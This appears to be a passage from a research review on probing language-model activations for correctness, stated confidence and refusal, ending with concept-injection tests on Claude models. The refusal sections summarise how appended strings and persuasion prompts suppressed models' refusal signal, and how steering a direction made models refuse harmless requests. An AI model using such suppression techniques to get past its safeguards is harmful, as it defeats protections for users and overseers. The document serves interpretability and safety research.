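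Some labels also depend on conventions that a model might reasonably not follow. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking for information, even if the user will probably want to book one. The probe could learn such conventions from 1,600 examples, while the model was given a written rule and four examples. The activations do contain information beyond the wording of the queries, since the probes scored 60% on 220 queries with misleading cues, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. But according to the paper, other prompts or further training might allow the models to state the labels correctly.

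Burns and colleagues' results also show how much labels can matter when probing for truth. A probe trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7% accuracy, 16.5 points above the models' own answers. A probe trained without labels beat those answers by only 4 points, about as much as the answers gained from the correction for bias. The label-free method may just be worse at finding information that the activations contain. Still, only the 4-point lead avoids the objection that the probe learned the task from its labels.

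### Difficulty, new datasets and persistence

A probe trained to predict whether answers are correct can succeed by detecting hard questions. Gekhman and colleagues explain that if the correct examples come mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, the probe may learn to distinguish the questions without assessing the answers. Made-up wrong answers are also a problem because the model assigns them low probability, so the probe may learn likelihood instead of correctness. The team therefore trained mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a correct answer from the model with a wrong one it had also produced.

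Kirin tested the effect of difficulty directly. A probe read the first 48 tokens of an Ouro model's reasoning on logic puzzles, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

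The probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time, so question difficulty does not fully explain its results. The 74% figure comes from 73 pairs and could easily be off by ten points. Another language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well, so much of what the probe found was already visible in the first model's writing.

Truth probes transfer poorly to new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat a simple measure taken from the model's output scores. The exceptions were mainly between datasets that needed similar skills, such as different collections of factual questions. If all tasks shared a single direction for truth, the probes should have done better, especially since the test also counted a probe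 as successful if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found another property that a correctness probe can follow. Tran trained a probe on the last layer to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was right, then froze the probe and had a user ask the question again. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its mistake on 81 items, covering 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, and fell when the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

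A measure of truth should not rise when a wrong answer stays the same. Tran suggests that in this model the probe's score is associated with answers that persist. The pattern held on questions outside the probe's training set, and results from Llama-3-8B gave it some support, but it did not hold on such questions in four other models. The finding is a reason for caution when interpreting a probe's score in later turns of a conversation, but it does not establish what truth probes measure in general.

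### Output signals that match the probe

The size of the gap also depends on which output the probe is compared with. Orgad and colleagues tested many. On trivia questions, these were the AUROCs for the probe at the answer token, the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its answer, and P(True):

| Model | Probe | Lowest token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
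| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

For the two base models, the token probability matched the probe, so the information was available from the output probabilities. Mistral-7B did poorly when asked directly about its own answer, which left a gap of 0.28 between the probe and P(True). Comparing the probe only with P(True) could therefore have wrongly suggested that the information was hidden inside the model.

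The probe still clearly outperformed output signals on some other tasks. On maths problems, it scored 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the lowest token probability. When the model had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to, the probe scored about 0.9 and the lowest token probability scored 0.53 to 0.62. Output signals match the probe on some tasks and in some models, so researchers need to compare the two in each study.

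In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made this check with unusual care, though for a property other than truth. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed only in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and used a symbolic solver to confirm that the detail could not affect the answer. They counted a set as sensitive if changing the detail substantially lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned to the correct answer.

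A probe at layer 18 of 28 (64% of the depth) predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. It clearly beat a classifier based on the problem's words (0.651), one based on the model's written reasoning (0.599) and another language model acting as judge (0.480). But a classifier trained on the uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. When the team scored this classifier and the probe on the same resamples of the problems, they could not tell which predicted better. The classifier was trained on the same labels as the probe, which is unusual for output signals in such comparisons.

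A fair test of whether a model's internal states contain information that its outputs don't express would have the probe and the model evaluate the same finished answers. It would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty gives no clue to correctness, and use test questions, and ideally datasets, that were not used to train the probe. It would also use the probe's training labels to fit the output signals and to train a classifier that reads only text. If the text classifier did as well as the probe, an accurate report from the model would not be evidence that it can access its internal states.

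Researchers also need to check whether the text a probe reads already states the answer. An earlier version of Kirin's test was meant to probe the model before it answered, but in one set, 56% of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion in the part the probe read.

Gekhman and colleagues come closest to this standard. They ranked the same candidates with every method, compared answers within a question, and included a direct question to the model. A simple text classifier could have learned little that helped on the test, because the test facts did not appear in training. However, they trained and tested their probe on the same four types of fact, and they compared it with each output signal separately. A trained combination of those signals might have come closer to the probe's performance. The results are good evidence that these models hold some facts that neither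 their answers nor P(True) reveals, though perhaps only a few in Llama's case. They don't show whether training the model to judge its own answers would make those facts reportable.

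## Where confidence forms and what the stated number reflects

Truth probes estimate from outside the model whether its answer is right. The model gives a similar estimate itself when a user asks how confident it is. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this estimate through the layers and the tokens of the prompt. They found that models mostly retrieve an estimate made while finishing the answer, rather than working one out from the question and answer when asked.

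### The prompt and its two key tokens

The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, the 62-layer model from the injection experiments. The model answered trivia questions, and in a separate run it received a prompt containing the question, its earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The instructions listed ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt ended with "Confidence:". Each class began with a different token, so the first token after the colon determined the rating. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

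Most of the experiments concern two tokens, the newline straight after the answer and the colon at the very end. The activations at the newline cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later in the text. If the model computed its confidence only on request, there would be no confidence state at the newline for an experimenter to change. (The prompt does open by announcing an answer the model gave earlier, so the model may already expect to have to judge it.)

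### From the answer to the newline to the number

The team built a confidence direction by averaging the activations from the 25 trials with the highest ratings and subtracting the average from the 25 with the lowest. The model answered correctly in all 50 trials, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the newline raised the rating and subtracting it had the opposite effect, most strongly at layers 21–25. At the final colon, the same procedure worked best at layers 30–35. It had no effect at the token after the newline, or at the colon before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first word.

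The next experiment tested whether the newline holds enough information to set the rating. The team replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, and high ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only above layer 30, which is unsurprising because the model computes the rating directly from the colon's top layer.

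Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the newline's activations with an average, without hiding the answer. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the model normally relies on the newline to some extent.

To test whether the newline holds an evaluation of the answer or only its content, which the model would evaluate later, the team copied the newline's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered a high rating, and activations from a high-confidence trial raised a low one. These shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between trials with similar ratings. The copied activations therefore carried some information about how good an answer seemed.

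Finally, the team blocked attention between particular tokens in 12 neighbouring layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and had few tokens between the newline and the final colon. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, and blocking the colon's access to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed only about 10%, the same as blocking its access to an irrelevant token. So the model passes information from the newline to the colon and doesn't evaluate the answer again at the colon.

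| Token | What the experiment did | Most effective layers of 62 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | Blocked its access to the answer | 22–28 | 35–45% |
| Newline | Added a confidence direction | 21–25 | 34–40% |
| Newline | Restored or averaged its activations | 25 | 40% |
| Newline | Swapped in activations from another trial | 26 | 42% |
| Final colon | Added a confidence direction | 30–35 | 48–56% |
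| Final colon | Blocked its access to the newline | 30–36 | 48–58% |

A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without a token position. The state at the newline can already change the rating at layer 25, whereas the state at the final colon has little influence until about layer 30. The layer numbers from the attention experiments are approximate because each one covers a window of 12 layers.

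The route is also more complicated than the table shows. In the original prompt, with over a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, blocking the direct link between them had no effect. Blocking the links from the newline to every later token changed 20% of the ratings, so the tokens in between probably relay the information. Magistral Small, a 40-layer reasoning model, kept its ratings when the team averaged out the newline, apparently because its written reasoning also carried the information. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route to the rating but not the only one.

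The model has enough layers for this kind of self-report. The stored judgment reaches the colon token by about layer 36, with 25 layers remaining. In the same model, detection of an injected concept depended most on layer 45, so different kinds of self-report may form at different depths.

### Where probes read confidence best

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict the rating. At the newline, the probe did best at about layer 40 (65% of the depth). The activations there explained 38% of the variation in ratings beyond what the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10%. The rating therefore reflects more than the token probabilities.

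Interventions at the newline token worked best about 15 layers before the layer where the probe performed best. By layer 40, the model has probably already moved the information it needs from the newline to the colon, so the probe would be decoding a state the model no longer uses. Probes could also decode the rating at tokens where adding the confidence direction had no effect.

Other studies trained probes to predict whether the answer is correct, not which rating the model will give. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, did this for five open models, using activations from before and after the model answered. The study judged the probes mainly by expected calibration error, or ECE. This measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

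ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Averaged across models, the probes were best calibrated at around layers 16 to 24 and often worse at higher layers. The table gives the ECE for four of the models, measured after they had answered factual questions, with relative depths in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
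|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.14 (25%) | 0.09 (50%) | 0.10 (75%) | 0.18 (100%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 0.10 (20%) | 0.08 (40%) | 0.11 (60%) | 0.13 (80%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.08 (20%) | 0.09 (40%) | 0.16 (60%) | 0.16 (80%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0.22 (13%) | 0.13 (25%) | 0.15 (38%) | 0.14 (50%) |

Layer 16 is halfway up Llama but only a quarter of the way up Qwen3-32B, so the same layer range covers different relative depths in different models. Evidence for a decline in the final layers comes mostly from Llama, because the layer-by-layer figures stop at layer 32, which is the last layer only in that model. The decline affects calibration more than the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC on these questions fell only from 0.79 at layer 16 to 0.78 at layer 32.

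In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of two reasoning models, using the last token before the answer, after the model had finished its written reasoning. The probes worked best at layers 21–27 of 40 in Qwen3-14B (53–68% depth) and layers 20–24 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B (59–71% depth). Probes near the output transferred less well to new datasets.

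Both studies tested Qwen3-14B on factual questions, but Kale found the best calibration much lower in the network, at 20–40% of its depth. The studies used different prompts, and one probed just before the answer while the other probed after it. Their disagreement is another reason not to assign confidence to a single depth.

The probes in Kale's study also outperformed the models' stated confidence. On factual questions, after the models had answered, the probes' ECE was 0.17 lower and their AUROC 0.10 higher. Part of the gain in calibration comes from the design of the test. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the examples. The probe could learn the proportion of right answers from its training data, but the model had no access to it. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so the 0.10 gain is better evidence that the activations contain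 information about correctness that the stated number lacks.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined how the information about accuracy inside a model relates to the information behind its stated confidence. They measured its accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers. One probe predicted this accuracy from activations at the end of a prompt that only asked for a solution. Another predicted the stated confidence from activations on a prompt that only asked for a rating.

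Both probes worked in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 21 of 28 (75% of the depth), the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. But the two probes used very different directions. The cosine between their weights, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is about what two random directions would give. It does not mean that the probes' predictions are unrelated. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂ reading the same activations h, the predictions vary together according to

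cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where Σ records how the activations vary together. If two perpendicular directions tend to rise and fall together across questions, the predictions will too.

Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests that applied both probes to the same activations and used ten directions for each property instead of one. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. The most closely related combinations of the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40. So most of the information is separate, but some overlaps.

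The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also changed with the prompt. This comparison computed the directions from average differences between high and low cases instead of probe weights. The cosine between them reached +0.26 at layer 21 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell to −0.63 at layer 15 (54% depth) when it also had to solve the problem.

The paper attributes this reversal to reasoning interfering with self-assessment. But the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The reversal therefore follows from what the model was about to do, not from reasoning it had already done.

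### Commitment and correctness

If the stated number does not closely follow accuracy, it may follow something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it follows the model's readiness to stand by its answer. The model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted each outcome:

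gap = AUROC for the decision to abstain − AUROC for correctness

The average gap was +0.16 across eight models (including four reasoning models) and several datasets and prompts. The gap was close to zero for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options.

A rating can predict the decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness even when it is purely an estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever its estimate falls below a cutoff, the estimate will predict the decision almost perfectly, but how well it predicts correctness will depend on its accuracy. To test this explanation in the four non-reasoning models, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49.

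The model's later decision whether to abstain was also easier to decode from its activations than the correctness of its answer. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran probed the token straight after the answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. A probe for the decision reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while a probe for correctness levelled off at 0.66 from around layer 30. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular. In Gemma 3 27B, the decision was easiest to decode at layer 32 (52% depth), and was again far easier to decode than correctness.

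Most of this information appeared only once the model had an answer. In Gemma 4, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68 at the last token of the question.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 arises partly because the probes had different targets. The same network makes the later decision from nearly the same text, so its activations should predict that decision well, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. The correctness probe's performance relative to the model's outputs is more informative. It did no better than the model's ratings and option probabilities combined, so at least at that token, the probe detected no information about correctness beyond what the outputs already gave.

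Kumaran also took the direction that separates high from low confidence ratings in Gemma 4's activations and removed the part it shared with the option probabilities. Shifting the activations toward low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. The rating and the decision to abstain therefore seem to draw on a common internal state.

### Unvoiced knowledge or a report of something else

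Miao and Ungar describe inaccurate stated confidence as a failure to read out a signal the model already has. Kumaran instead interprets the stated number as a partial report of a real internal state that reflects how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct.

The swapping experiments suggest that the model doesn't simply fail to access its internal state. The rating depends on a state that the model forms before the request and carries internally to the final colon, so in that sense the state is reportable. If the rating is wrong, the error may be in what the model stored at the newline rather than in how it retrieved it.

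There is also good evidence that models hold information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on other question sets. On EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B was right only 27% of the time, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and the probe 0.014. The probe's AUROC was also higher, at 0.913 compared with 0.812. The probe was trained without labels from EntityQuestions, so it could not have learned that dataset's difficulty or conventions from them.

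The probe mainly detects whether the model knows the subject of the question. Its AUROC for ranking right and wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. This may help explain why Kumaran's correctness probe found so little on a different task, which used difficult questions with four answer options.

The commitment account also has a difficulty, because the rating could be an accurate report of a poor estimate of correctness. A model that wrongly judges an answer to be correct will both rate it highly and stand by it. Removing the option probabilities does not rule this out, because they are only a proxy for the model's own judgment. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer before the model responds could distinguish the two explanations. Willingness to commit should fall, while an estimate of correctness should stay the same.

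The evidence fits a combination of these accounts. The model stores a judgment that shapes both its rating and its later decision, but that judgment leaves out some of the information about correctness that is present elsewhere in the activations.

### Training a model to state its probe's score

If the activations contain the missing information, it should be possible to make the stated number reflect it. Miao and Ungar did this by using the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then adding enough of the confidence direction to bring the model's rating to that target. On maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B. They added the direction at 75% of the depth in Qwen and Llama and 84% in Mistral. Because the probe supplied the target number, the improvement doesn't show whether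 the model can arrive at it unaided.

Xi and colleagues trained the model itself to state the number. Qwen3-14B wrote 20 responses to each training question, and the probe at layer 24 (60%) scored them. The team replaced every confidence stated in a response with the probe's score and left the reasoning and answer unchanged. Another language model filtered out responses whose wording didn't fit the new number. The team then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses. The trained model stated its confidence in ordinary text, without the probe.

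The table compares this with other ways of improving the number. The last two columns show averages over three datasets not used in training.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original number, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on the original ratings | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
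| Training on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Training on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Training on the original ratings changed little, so the improvement comes from the probe's scores and not from further training alone. Rescaling worked well on TriviaQA but transferred poorly. It also cannot improve the ranking of answers, because it only stretches or shrinks the existing numbers.

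The most informative comparison is with measured accuracy, the share of sampled answers that were right. This share estimates the model's accuracy on a training question more closely than the probe's score does, yet training on it gave worse results. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to state what its own activations encode, but can only memorise what they don't encode, question by question. If so, the trained model draws on internal information when it states a number.

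The trained model could also have learned from the wording of questions which topics it tends to get wrong. Swapping its activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did in Gemma, would show whether the confidence it states depends on the state that the probe reads.

Training also passes the probe's weaknesses on to the model. The team repeated the procedure on multiple-choice questions, presenting each question's options in four different orders. When the original model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders, the probe gave that answer an average score of 0.67, and the trained model's stated confidence was also high.

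## When refusal can be read and whether models can predict it

Like the decision to abstain, a refusal depends only on the model, its prompt and any randomness in how it picks words. A refusal should therefore be easier than correctness to read from the activations, and easier for the model to predict. Researchers have tested each of these, but no study appears to have tested both on the same model.

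### Reading a refusal before the reply

A chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so a probe there reads a state that comes from the prompt alone.

The simplest readout uses the model's output. Refusals usually begin with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so the probability of the tokens that open them indicates how likely a refusal is. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, added up these probabilities to get a total P and calculated

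refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

For Gemma 2B, the probability of the single token "I" was enough to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones.

The team also looked for a refusal signal in the internal activations of 13 open chat models. At each layer and each template token after the request, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one with the most influence on refusals, which is the "single direction" of the title. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga.

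In Qwen 1.8B, the activations at the last token had a large component along this direction when the model was about to refuse a harmful instruction, and a small one when the instruction was harmless. Appending a string that made the model comply with the same harmful instructions reduced this component to about the level for harmless ones, while a random string of the same length left it high. The component therefore tracked whether the model would refuse more than whether the request was harmful.

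The chosen layers ranged from 26% of the depth in Llama-2 70B to 78% in Qwen 72B. The team selected each direction by its effect on behaviour, so these are not the depths at which refusal becomes decodable. They also excluded the top 20% of layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a refusal.

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured decoding depth more directly by training a probe at every layer to predict from the last prompt token whether the model would refuse. The AUROC was highest at layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, both 69% of the depth. Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 12 (38%) in the closely related Llama-3 8B, but at the fifth token from the end rather than the last.

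The layer where a refusal is easiest to read may not be the layer that produces it. When Miao and colleagues added the probe's direction in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 24%, while a random direction did not raise them. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's direction and a random one had the same small effect. A combination of 32 related features worked better in both models.

These readouts are already good enough to be useful. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the last prompt token to predict whether a model would refuse if it always picked the most likely next token. When the classifier's refusal score is below a cutoff, their system skips the slower step of generating the first few words to check. They set the cutoff so that at most 0.5% of the refusals in their calibration data would skip this check.

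### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, so they acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

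At the last token of the user's request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the whole prompt they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore seems to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

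Next, the team asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model output "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the output to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes tests in which a model is asked whether a request is harmful. One reader objected that "No" answers this question rather than refusing to answer it. The team replied that the refusal direction mainly promotes words that carry the meaning of refusal. One of the paper's examples supports this. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the model's correct "Certainly" to "No", so the model denied that the request was harmful. A probe for refusal may therefore detect something closer to a push toward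 certain words than to a judgment that the request should be declined.

The harmfulness signal can also remain readable when the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from this signal and tested it on harmful prompts that had used persuasion to keep Qwen2 from refusing. The classifier labelled 75% of them harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

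Refusal can also change when harmfulness does not. Miao and colleagues put a sentence expressing emotion before harmless requests and left the task unchanged. The activations moved toward refusal, and the refusal rate rose from 6% to 23% in Qwen3-8B and from 17% to 21% in Llama.

Later work has kept the distinction. *HARC* (2026) trains models to link the two directions more tightly, as a defence against prompts that suppress them. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks the harmfulness signal through all the layers and classifies a prompt by how the signal changes across them, including where it first appears. This method outperformed earlier ones based on activations, which suggests that no single layer contains all the decodable information about harmfulness.

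### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer, which seems to involve a partly different internal state. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety or content grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests.

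In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B failed to answer correctly. The model declined 147 of them and answered 402 incorrectly. Kazei trained a probe at every layer, on the last prompt token, to predict which would happen.

The probe's accuracy rose through the layers and peaked at 89.4% in layer 28, the last. The best of four classifiers given only the question and simple facts about it reached 82.0%, so the activations added 7.4 points. The probe's lead grew to 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions about events after the model's training cutoff. All the refusals concerned such events, which might have made them easy to spot in the full set of questions.

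The peak is weak evidence about depth because every layer from 16 to 28 (57–100% of the depth) came within one standard deviation of it. The last layer is also a single step from the output, and the probe there was mostly detecting the first word of the reply. When Kazei applied the model's output step to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", and nearly all of the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff".

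A reply can open like a refusal and still give an answer. Kazei added a refusal direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a high enough strength, every reply opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest went on to answer the question.

The results also varied between models:

| Model | Best layer | Probe's lead over the best prompt-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
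| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 of 28 | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 of 26 | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 of 28 | 2.2 points |

On these questions, the Llama probe's lead over a classifier based on the question's words is within the noise, though a refusal probe led by 18 and 25 points on two other question sets. The Qwen probe's lead is sensitive to the labels, falling from 7.7 to 3.9 points when another model regraded the answers with web search.

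### Asking models whether they will refuse

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether four large models could predict their own refusals. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and each also had two paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and Gondil compared the response with the prediction.

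The last two columns show requests on which a model's behaviour varied between versions.

| Model | All requests | Refused 20–40% of the time | Refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The drop in accuracy on variable requests is partly unavoidable. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, the best prediction, even with that rate known, is "comply", which is right 70% of the time. The Claude models' accuracy of 75% to 79% is close to the maximum possible from knowing the refusal rates.

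Llama's low overall score comes mainly from predicting refusal too often. Gondil separated this bias from the ability to tell the two outcomes apart, using

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it predicted it would refuse. The function z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. Llama's d′ was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25.

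The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 points and left GPT-5.2 at 56.8%.

### Predicting a refusal from the request alone

A model can predict its refusals without any access to its internal state. Anyone familiar with chatbots could guess that one will refuse to help build a bomb, and a model's training data includes a lot about how chatbots behave. The model may also have learned which kinds of request it tends to refuse, and be able to apply that knowledge to a request as it would to any other text.

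Gondil's study doesn't compare the models with an outside observer, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how well one would do. Models refused 0.3% of the requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the level above. An observer who knew only the harm level Gondil assigned to each request could predict refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest. If the models answered everything at the two lowest levels and refused everything at the highest, those predictions would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4's score.

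The errors also suggest that models base their predictions on how harmful a request seems. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times, and its errors were most common on requests labelled "likely harmful". Models' own harm ratings were the best predictor of an error, though a weak one (a correlation of 0.27). GPT-5.2 fits this pattern less well, since it made both kinds of error about equally often.

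Zhao and colleagues' results offer a possible reason. When a model is asked whether it would refuse a request, it can represent how harmful the request is, but it is about to output "yes" or "no" rather than a refusal. The refusal state that probes read at the end of an ordinary prompt may therefore never form. If so, the model's predictions would be wrong mainly for harmful requests that it answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

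Researchers disagree about whether models have any further insight into their own policies. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to separate a model's knowledge of its own policy from what an outsider could infer, and concluded that frontier models have privileged access to their policies. But Kazei cites work by Singh and others that traced apparent introspection to information in the prompt.

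### The missing comparison

Probes seem to predict refusals about as accurately as models predict their own. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a refusal probe on the last layer, at the token where a model finishes its written reasoning. The probe was right 89.2% of the time on a mix of harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts that only seem harmful. The model refused about half of them. The probe's accuracy is close to the 88.9% that GPT-5.2 achieved when predicting its own refusals in Gondil's study. But the models and prompts differ, and the share of borderline requests affects both figures, so this doesn't show which method is better.

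A proper comparison would use one open model and one set of requests. The model would predict its response to each request, and a probe would read its internal state at the last token of the same request in an ordinary prompt. A classifier that sees only the text, and a second model told to predict the first, would show how much can be inferred without access to the first model's internal state. The most informative requests would be those where refusal doesn't match harmfulness, such as Miao and colleagues' emotional versions of harmless requests. If the probe predicted these refusals and the model did no better than the classifier and the second model, the refusal would be decodable but the model would not be reporting it.

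Even a model that predicted its refusals better than outsiders did might rely only on good knowledge of its policy. To test whether it can report the refusal state itself, experimenters could present the request in the ordinary format, including the template's closing tokens, and then ask about the coming response. Later tokens could then read the refusal state from those positions. If shifting that state changed the model's prediction while the text stayed the same, the prediction would depend on the state and not only on the request.

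## The depth at which Claude reports injected concepts

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a concept that an experimenter adds to its internal states. Lindsey ran this test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and repeated it at different layers. Opus 4.1 reported the added concepts most often when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The reason that depth works best is less clear, because each layer received a different vector.

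### How the test works

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "secrecy" and "algorithms", using nearly the same method as the Gemma3-27B experiments. Each recording comes from a point where the model is about to discuss the word, so the vector may encode both the concept and a readiness to talk about it.

The prompt was also much the same, with a warning about injected thoughts and a question about whether the model detects one. Control trials used this prompt without injecting a vector.

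Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply passed if it was coherent and the tested model claimed to notice an injected thought and identified the right word or something close to it. A reply failed if it was garbled, described imaginary surroundings, or included the word before the tested model claimed to notice anything.

The rule about order ensures that a "yes" can't be based on the model reading the word in its own reply. The grading instructions were a little looser, because they allowed the model to mention the detection together with the word. One example of a passing reply began "I find myself being drawn to the idea of". Simply pushing the model toward the word could produce that sentence, so such a reply is weaker evidence than a plain "yes" followed by the word.

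The design follows from Lindsey's four conditions for a report, which the study calls criteria for introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | What tests it here |
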